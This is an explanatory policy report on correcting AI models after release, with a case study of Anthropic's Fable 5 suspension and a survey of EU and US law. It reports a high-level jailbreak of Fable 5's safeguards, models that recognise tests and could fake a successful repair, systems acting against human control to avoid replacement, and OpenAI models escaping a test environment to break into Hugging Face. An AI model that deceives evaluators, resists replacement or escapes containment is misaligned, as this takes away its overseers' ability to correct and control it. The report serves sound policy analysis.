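# Should regulators require proof that an AI model can be corrected after release?

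## What correcting a released model involves

Correctability is an AI developer's ability to stop harmful behaviour in a model after releasing it, including behaviour nobody knew about at release. A regulator could require developers to show, before releasing a powerful model, that they could patch, roll back, steer or retrain away harmful behaviour discovered later.

The case for requiring proof that a model can be corrected is that a model can pass every test before release and still become dangerous months later. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and that developers can miss them. Some capabilities appear only after testing, because users connect a model to new tools or find better ways of prompting it, as O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) pointed out in *Deployment Corrections*. Developers also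 ship small updates that may skip the full round of checks.

### The parts of a released model

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and a training program adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong, so nobody writes out the rules the model follows. An engineer can usually fix a fault in ordinary software by finding the faulty line of code and rewriting it, but a model has no such line. Its developer has to change its behaviour indirectly, by training it further or adding controls around it.

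The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science of AI risk, distinguishes a model from the system built around it, using GPT-5 and ChatGPT as an example. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. Such a system usually includes written instructions that the developer places before every conversation to set the model's tone and limits. It may also include safety filters, which are separate automated systems that check requests and answers and block some of them.

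Other companies then build products on the model. A shop's customer service chatbot may run on someone else's model. Makers of agents also add software, known as scaffolding, that gives the model a memory, a web browser and the use of a computer, so that it can carry out a task with little supervision.

A fault can lie in any of these layers. If a shop's chatbot promises refunds that the shop does not offer, adding a sentence to its instructions may fix it. If the underlying model will explain how to make a nerve agent, every product built on it has the problem, and the shop cannot fix it.

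### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a contracted cloud firm controls, and users reach it over a network. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models whose weights, code and training data are all public. The main distinction for correction is whether the weights can be downloaded.

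| Part | Who can change it in a hosted model | Who can change it in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer; customers can train their own variant if the developer offers that service | Anyone with a copy |
| Instructions | The developer, with additions from firms that build on the model | Whoever runs the copy |
| Safety filters | The developer; firms that build on the model can add their own | Whoever runs the copy, who can also leave them out |
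| Products and agents | The firm that built them, though the developer can cut off its access | The firm that built them; the developer has no technical hold over it |

The host of a closed model can fix it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the old one stays in circulation, and only users who choose to install the new version get the fix. Websites that distribute models can delete their copies, which deters casual users more than determined ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes open release as irreversible, whereas a developer can still open a closed model later.

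Hosting does not guarantee control either. A developer may sell access through several cloud firms. When Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 after a suspension, it still had to re-enable access on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Weights can also leak. A thief who copied them would have something very like an open-weight model, though no confirmed public case was known as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

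### The kinds of correction

Withdrawal, the bluntest correction, stops further supply of a model, while a recall also takes back or disables what users already have. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days because it produced made-up information. O'Brien and colleagues cite both cases and also describe partial withdrawals, in which a developer bans particular users, caps the number of requests, or limits access to vetted customers such as emergency services.

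A rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began restoring the earlier version three days later.

A safety filter blocks harmful requests and answers without changing the model itself. A developer that learns its model is writing malicious software could add a filter that blocks any answer resembling such code. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter, although Tse and colleagues think filters on open-weight models still prevent some accidents and deter unskilled abusers.

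Steering means adjusting a model's internal activity while it produces an answer, without changing its weights. For example, a developer that had found the pattern of activity associated with flattery could weaken that pattern in every conversation.

Retraining changes the model's weights. Developers can briefly train the existing model further or build a new one from scratch, which is far more expensive and now costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. After the flattery episode, OpenAI took the cheaper approach. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes a change in how the company collects and uses feedback, so that long-term satisfaction counts for more.

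Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or skills from a model. Retraining a model to refuse requests for a stranger's home address might leave the address in the model. Successful unlearning would remove it, but researchers have often found that the supposedly lost knowledge was only hidden.

Developers also talk of patching, which means making a targeted change to address one fault, such as adding a filter rule or briefly retraining the model. They often make a fast correction first while they work on a slower one. OpenAI, for example, first restored the earlier version of GPT-4o and then continued testing other fixes.

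### One repair, the next repair, and proof

The GPT-4o rollback corrected one fault, the model's flattery of users, because the previous version flattered them less. If the fault had been an ability to break into power stations, the previous version might well have had it too. O'Brien and colleagues allow for this, and their shutdown option includes withdrawing earlier versions when it is unclear whether going back would help.

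To be able to correct future faults, a developer has to make arrangements beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues propose arrangements borrowed from cybersecurity. Someone has to monitor how people use the model and decide in advance what would trigger action. Someone also needs the authority to restrict the model, and customers who depend on it need a fallback. Much of a model's correctability therefore depends on the organisation, and an inspector who examined only the weights would miss this.

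A developer could have all of this in place and still be unable to convince outsiders that its model can be corrected. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities from an international scientific meeting, defines assurance as the process of determining whether a system performs as expected, and gives outside evaluators a role in checking developers' claims. Those evaluators need deep access to models that companies guard closely. One ideal is an arrangement in which the evaluator cannot read the weights and the developer does not know which tests the evaluator runs. A claim that a model can be corrected is also hard to check because it covers faults that nobody has found yet. A record of past repairs is some evidence, but mostly about similar faults.

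Under a proof requirement, a developer would have to show before release that it can correct the model, and could not release it otherwise. An order after release requires the regulator to learn of the danger, decide that it is serious enough, and find somebody able to act. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later.

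Anthropic could obey the order because it hosted the models. If the developer of an open-weight model received the same order, every downloaded copy would keep running. A condition of release is partly meant to ensure that a developer can carry out a later order. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to require a risk assessment and perhaps a licence before release, then a new assessment whenever important information about the model turns up.

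### Collingridge's dilemma

The reasoning behind such a condition is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowledge of the harm and the power to change the technology, and that people rarely have both at once. Early in a technology's life, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" (quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996). By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

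Collingridge used the car to show how a technology becomes hard to change. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the smog or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time the harms were clear, decades later, too much else depended on the car. Collingridge called this entrenchment: technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. O'Brien and colleagues worry that the same could happen with AI. They observe that Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw because little depended on them yet.

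Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve the problem, so he looked for ways to keep technologies easy to change after their effects became known. He advised people to prefer decisions they can correct, where a mistake shows up quickly and cheaply, does little damage in the meantime, and costs little to undo. Genus and Stirling (2018) report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he also urged keeping several options open and favouring low fixed costs where the cost of a remedy is unknown. He distrusted projects with long lead times, huge units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and his cases included nuclear power and the space shuttle.

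By those signs, a leading AI model is a mixed case. Training one takes a great deal of money and many specialised chips, which makes it similar to a nuclear power station. But OpenAI started replacing a hosted version within three days, far faster than anyone has replaced a reactor.

Croy thought Collingridge's dilemma too stark and doubted his advice. He argued that people can predict the effects of many technologies to some degree before it is too late to act. He added that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and if early prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge held, nobody can measure that cost in time or say how much flexibility is worth buying. Collingridge had held that one can judge a system's flexibility without knowing what will happen to it. Croy replied that the mistakes might be rare or trivial, so paying for flexibility makes sense only if someone can predict,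 at least roughly, that they will be bad enough to justify the expense. He would have settled for keeping some correctable options among those under development.

The same disagreement applies to AI with little change. If Collingridge was right, an inspector can rate a developer's ability to fix a model without knowing the fault in advance, but if Croy was right, the regulator also needs a forecast of faults, if only to decide how much ability to require. Anderljung and colleagues provide a rough forecast for frontier AI, naming help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. This answers Croy for the dangers they list, but not for the faults nobody has thought of, which are a large part of what correctability is supposed to cover.

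### Correctability and corrigibility

Collingridge called an easily corrected decision "corrigible", and the word has since acquired another meaning. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, a corrigible model is disposed to let its developers change it or switch it off, without deceiving them or working around them. Correctability is the developer's ability to correct the model, rather than a disposition of the model itself.

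A developer can have control over a model that resists correction, or lack control over one that accepts it. If a hosted model resisted correction, its developer could still shut it down. The developer of an open-weight model would have no way to reach the copies other people hold, even though the model might accept every correction.

After retraining a model to correct it, the developer judges success by observing how the model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues raise the possibility that a deceptive model could detect when it is being tested and behave as the developer wants, so a repair might look complete when it isn't. Tse and colleagues note that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* cites experiments in which current systems acted against human control, for instance to avoid being replaced, but judges that their abilities are still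 too weak for them to escape it.

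## A model withdrawn, repaired and released again: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the order against Claude Fable 5 was the first in which the US government explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, withdrew Fable 5, added a safeguard and released it again in under three weeks. Few developers have had to correct a model so publicly, or with a government deciding when the repair was good enough.

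### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It explained at the launch that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, which lets defenders use the company's strongest hacking models to find and fix security flaws in important software. Fable 5 was open to everyone, but its safety filters checked for requests about cyberattacks, most questions in biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When a filter detected one of these, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

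Anthropic set these filters to err on the side of blocking. By its own early count, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. Outside testers had searched for flaws for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic expected people to find more jailbreaks after release, so it began keeping all traffic with the two models for 30 days to help catch them.

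The jailbreak that mattered came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan.

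### Nine hours on 12 June

According to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government telephoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

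Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own staff. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States because US export rules can treat showing them a technology as exporting it. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody the same evening. It had not prepared for the partial withdrawal that the order called for.

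Anthropic switched off a hosted model less than five hours after a formal order. The earlier delay seems to have been about whether to do it. Officials blamed the company's "recklessness" and complained that it had dismissed their concerns, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic answered that the officials had given no details and that the company had never refused to fix anything. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Whichever account is right, the model stayed available until the company was under a legal order, so a developer's power to withdraw a model is of limited use to a regulator that cannot compel the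 developer to use it.

The shutdown was also easy in some respects. Fable 5 was three days old, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models kept running. Collingridge's worry about entrenchment would apply far more to a model that hospitals and banks had spent a year building into their systems.

Anthropic complied and objected the same day, saying that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It argued that leading developers could hardly release new models if every such finding led to a recall. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask, among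 other things, what criteria he would use to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). At that point nobody outside the talks knew what Anthropic would have to fix or what standard the fix would have to meet.

### How serious was the fault?

Anthropic re-examined the Amazon findings using other models and reported on 30 June that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. These included Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw.

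Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it had some outside support. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. Over 40 security specialists signed a letter arguing that other leading models had the same issue, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Administration officials still considered the problem much more serious, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities.

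The evidence favours Anthropic on what Amazon's researchers demonstrated, but it is weaker on what other people might have done with the technique. Even if several models can find the same simple flaws, the jailbreak might also have let Fable 5 find difficult ones that the others would miss. Anthropic said the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models, but that remains the company's own judgement.

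If Anthropic was right, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers, because they could have done the same work with Kimi K2.7, which no one could have recalled.

### The repair

By Sunday 14 June, Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington. Herrera and Nolan report that talks reached an impasse two days later. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can yet build.

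Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Lutnick allowed Anthropic on 26 June to restore it to more than 100 US companies and agencies. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns. The obvious safeguard was the list of approved customers, which limited who could use the model without changing what it could do.

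Fable 5 was meant for the general public, so limiting access to a list of customers would not work. Working with the government, Anthropic instead trained a new safety filter to recognise and block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. By Anthropic's own measurement, the filter stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic said, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

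Anthropic's announcement did not include the number of attempts the 99% was based on, or how much the testers varied them. Attackers can also keep trying. If a technique works 1% of the time and each try is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's monitoring might catch them first, and the company says a success would yield little. For a more dangerous fault, a residual failure rate of 1% (the share of cases in which the behaviour still occurs after the repair) could be far too high.

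The figure also covers only the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic did not publish a success rate for the new filter against other jailbreaks, and it repeated that it is probably impossible to make any model resist all of them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) noted that the UK AI Security Institute had got past Fable 5's safeguards within days during pre-release testing.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tested the safeguards. Anthropic said they agreed that these were "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) attributes both that verdict and the 99% figure to the company. Outside testing is stronger evidence than a developer's word, but here the public learned the testers' opinion from the developer, without numbers. Anthropic also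 said that CAISI's praise covered both the old and new safeguards. Amazon had already got past the old ones, so the praise does not show how much the repair helped.

When the new filter blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. The repair keeps such requests away from the stronger model, but some users may still get the answer they wanted.

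Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The repair took at most 18 days and may have taken less, since the two sides spent much of that time negotiating and Anthropic did not say when the filter was ready. The government did not publish a standard that the filter had met. When the controls ended, Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

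### What the repair cost users

Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would block more harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging, but did not estimate how many more. Mercor, a company that runs AI benchmarks, tested the model before the June launch and again after its re-release.

| Mercor's test | June launch | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering, overall | 65.5% | 54.8% |
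| Building and connecting systems | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Debugging from the records of running software | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Office-type professional work | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The percentages are the share of tasks the model solved at the first attempt. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives a margin of error of 6.2 points either way for the overall June score, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But nearly all the loss came in debugging, where Anthropic had warned that the filter would interfere, and office work hardly changed. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* also attributes the loss to the filter. The repaired Fable 5 was still 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on software engineering.

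A fall like this after a correction is called a regression. Moussouris argued, in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, that it hurt defenders rather than attackers. Debugging is a large part of defending a computer system, and most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, while attackers can turn to foreign or open-weight models. Her firm helps organisations deal with vulnerabilities, so she speaks for the users who lost most, but Mercor's debugging scores support her argument.

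Some of the burden on users may be temporary. In August Anthropic adjusted its biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic had also promised to refine the cybersecurity filter. A developer in a hurry can block too much at first and narrow the filter later, but users are worse off until it does.

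### The terms of return

According to Sobhan, who draws on Reuters, Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke these commitments.

Anthropic itself listed more commitments. It promised to give designated government partners early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. After a significant jailbreak, it would notify the government quickly and hand over the new safeguards for independent testing. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary industry standard.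 Separately, it set up a scheme for researchers to report jailbreaks and began building a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It was also drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

Most of these promises concern finding faults and reporting them to the government. The closest to a promise of correctability is that, for the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic said it would start putting preliminary fixes in place as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It did not promise to finish a repair by any deadline, or to show before its next release that it could repair a kind of fault it had not seen before.

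### A fault that suited a quick repair

Amazon's researchers had found the June jailbreak and reported it to Anthropic with reproducible examples, so Anthropic knew what behaviour to train a filter against. If criminals had found the jailbreak first, Anthropic would have had to notice it in its traffic, and the criminals would have kept anything they had already learned from the model.

The filter also didn't remove the model's underlying hacking ability. Anthropic deliberately kept that ability in Mythos 5, which runs on the same model, because defenders wanted it. That was a reasonable choice for a hosted model whose filters Anthropic controls, as long as nobody steals the weights.

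Some faults would be much harder for a filter to catch. If Fable 5 had been hiding its own mistakes during long tasks for users, the requests and most of the answers would have looked ordinary. Anthropic would probably have had to retrain the model and then find a way to check whether it still hid mistakes, neither of which it had to attempt in June 2026.

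## What regulators can already order, and what has been proposed

Existing AI laws mostly require developers to report serious incidents. Some also let a government order a model off the market, and a few proposals would make developers keep a working way to shut a model down. None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States and China requires developers to prove before release that a model can be corrected. Nor does the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026.

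| Law or proposal | Report incidents | Withdraw a model when ordered | Keep a means of shutdown | Demonstrate repair before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Yes | Yes | Not explicitly | No |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | No | No | No |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI (in force) | Yes, for illegal content | Yes | No | No |
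| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill, 2026) | Yes | Yes, after certain incidents | Yes | No |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Yes | Through a court | Yes | No |

### How the European Union could order a correction

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of widespread harm across the EU that is specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who drafted the accompanying code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

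The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's newsletter.

If the Commission heard that a newer model was helping people break into hospital computers, it would probably start by talking to the developer. In its guidance on these enforcement powers, the Commission calls such talks "a first tool of choice". If they did not settle the matter, the Commission could use Article 91 of the Act to request documents and other information by a set date. A developer that sent incomplete or misleading answers would risk a fine.

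Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, evaluate the model when the answers are insufficient or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can also have independent experts do the evaluation. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026, evaluators may get the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while they interact with it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. With this access, evaluators could check a repair themselves instead of relying on the developer's figures.

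Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, perhaps by adding a safety filter or retraining the model, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although this request is harsher, the article does not require an evaluation first, only that the request be necessary and appropriate. The Commission would probably want an evaluation anyway, to defend its decision if the developer went to court.

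Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. Under the July regulation, it can reopen the case if the developer breaks its promise or the fix does not work. This gives developers a reason to make repairs last, but only for faults the Commission already knows about.

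Under Article 93 the Commission makes requests, but Article 101 lets it fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel or change the fine.

In an emergency, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the Act. The power might therefore not apply to a developer that followed every rule but released a model with a dangerous fault nobody could have foreseen. If it didn't apply, the Commission would have to rely on a request under Article 93.

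### Recall as a threat

On 11 September 2026, a reporter asked the Commission about recent incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes the remark from the news agency AFP and notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

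In practice, the Commission has mostly asked companies for information. According to Cornelißen, it sent formal information requests to more than 30 companies in late August. In October the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, names OpenAI and Anthropic as the recipients. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies in early December and that formal investigations could open that month.

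In the best known of the incidents, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company uses only in-house may still fall under the Act.

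A correctability rule that applied only from release would have a similar gap, because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

### What it means to recall a model

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to recall a model, but the Act defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems, the products built around models. Under Article 3, a recall is any measure that aims to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop a system from reaching the market. The amendments of July 2026 did not change either definition (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*).

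The definitions fit a hosted model fairly well, because its developer can disable it by cutting off access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This would also disable every product that depends on the model, including those whose makers had done nothing wrong. Because the Act governs the EU market, a developer could comply with a recall there and keep selling the model elsewhere.

They fit open-weight models badly. The definition of recall covers systems made available to "deployers", a term that leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist's downloaded copy would fall outside it. The definition also depends on what a measure aims to do, so a developer might satisfy it by taking down the download page and asking users to delete their copies, even though most of the copies could keep running.

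Neither definition covers repair. Patches, rollbacks and retraining would all count as "mitigation measures" under Article 93, which does not specify how well they must work.

### The European code of practice

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's broad duties into more specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed. The Commission also takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

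Signatories promise to release a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. If they later find that the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, they must add safeguards and assess the risks again. They must also restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but must justify them in a document that the AI Office can read.

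Some of the other promises would make a model easier to correct. The developer has to monitor the model after release and make particular managers responsible for responding to serious incidents. Its safeguards must be robust enough against jailbreaks and attempts to train them away. Before release, it also has to tell the AI Office the foreseeable conditions under which its argument that the model is safe would no longer hold, which is the kind of rough forecast Croy considered necessary.

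Under one promise, a developer must finish a full new risk assessment before releasing a change so large that the model's earlier safety argument may no longer hold. This could slow down a repair. A new filter would probably not require a new assessment, but heavy retraining might. The faulty version could stay in use during the assessment unless the developer withdrew it.

The Code does not require a developer to rehearse a withdrawal, or to show that it could repair a kind of fault it has not seen before. A developer could follow the Code carefully and discover only in an emergency that its repair methods do not work.

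### Reporting incidents in Europe

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code sets deadlines that depend on the harm.

| What the model was involved in | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
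| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

In its first report, the developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about the incident. A final report, due within 60 days of the incident being resolved, must analyse the cause. There is currently little evidence of how quickly developers repair their models or how often the repairs fail. Over several years, these reports could give the AI Office a record of both for each developer.

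The record would have gaps, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody has shown that it hurt anyone, so a similar finding in Europe might not be reportable. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be to be reportable.

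### What US authorities can do now

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* explains that the US Congress has not agreed on a federal framework for AI, which leaves AI to state laws and general-purpose statutes. The government therefore used export controls against Fable 5. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary government vetting of AI models, so a developer can decline it and still release its model.

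The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models trained on users' photos without proper consent. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid's settlement required it to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them.

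Deletion is more final than withdrawal, because the company cannot fix the model and put it back on sale. But the FTC's power comes from a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer might break that ban by telling customers it could correct a model when it knew it couldn't, but simply releasing a model it could not correct would not obviously break it.

Two states have laws aimed at the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, including how they would respond to critical safety incidents. Developers must report such an incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties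 of up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

Both laws rely mainly on public disclosure. A large developer has to follow the framework it publishes, but it decides how ambitious that framework is. A developer that published a weak plan for correcting its models and followed it would probably be in compliance.

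### From SB 1047 to the AI Kill Switch Act

California nearly went further in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. That meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, but only where the developer controlled them, so copies on other people's computers did not count. The developer would also have had to describe in advance the conditions for using the shutdown.

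Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

The AI Kill Switch Act (2026) would bring back the shutdown requirement at the federal level. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at cloud computing market prices, if the company also earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. A new company with a powerful model and few customers would therefore not be covered at first, although the Department of Homeland Security would have to revise the definitions every year.

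A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider requiring graduated responses, such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Disabling a capability comes closest to a repair. After considering these options, the department could still require only an off switch.

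### When the government could use the switch

The department could order a company to act only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident is covered if the system's unintended behaviour kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. It is also covered if the system interferes with an instruction to shut it down, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, or pursues a goal nobody intended (a loss of control). Incidents during structured testing do not count.

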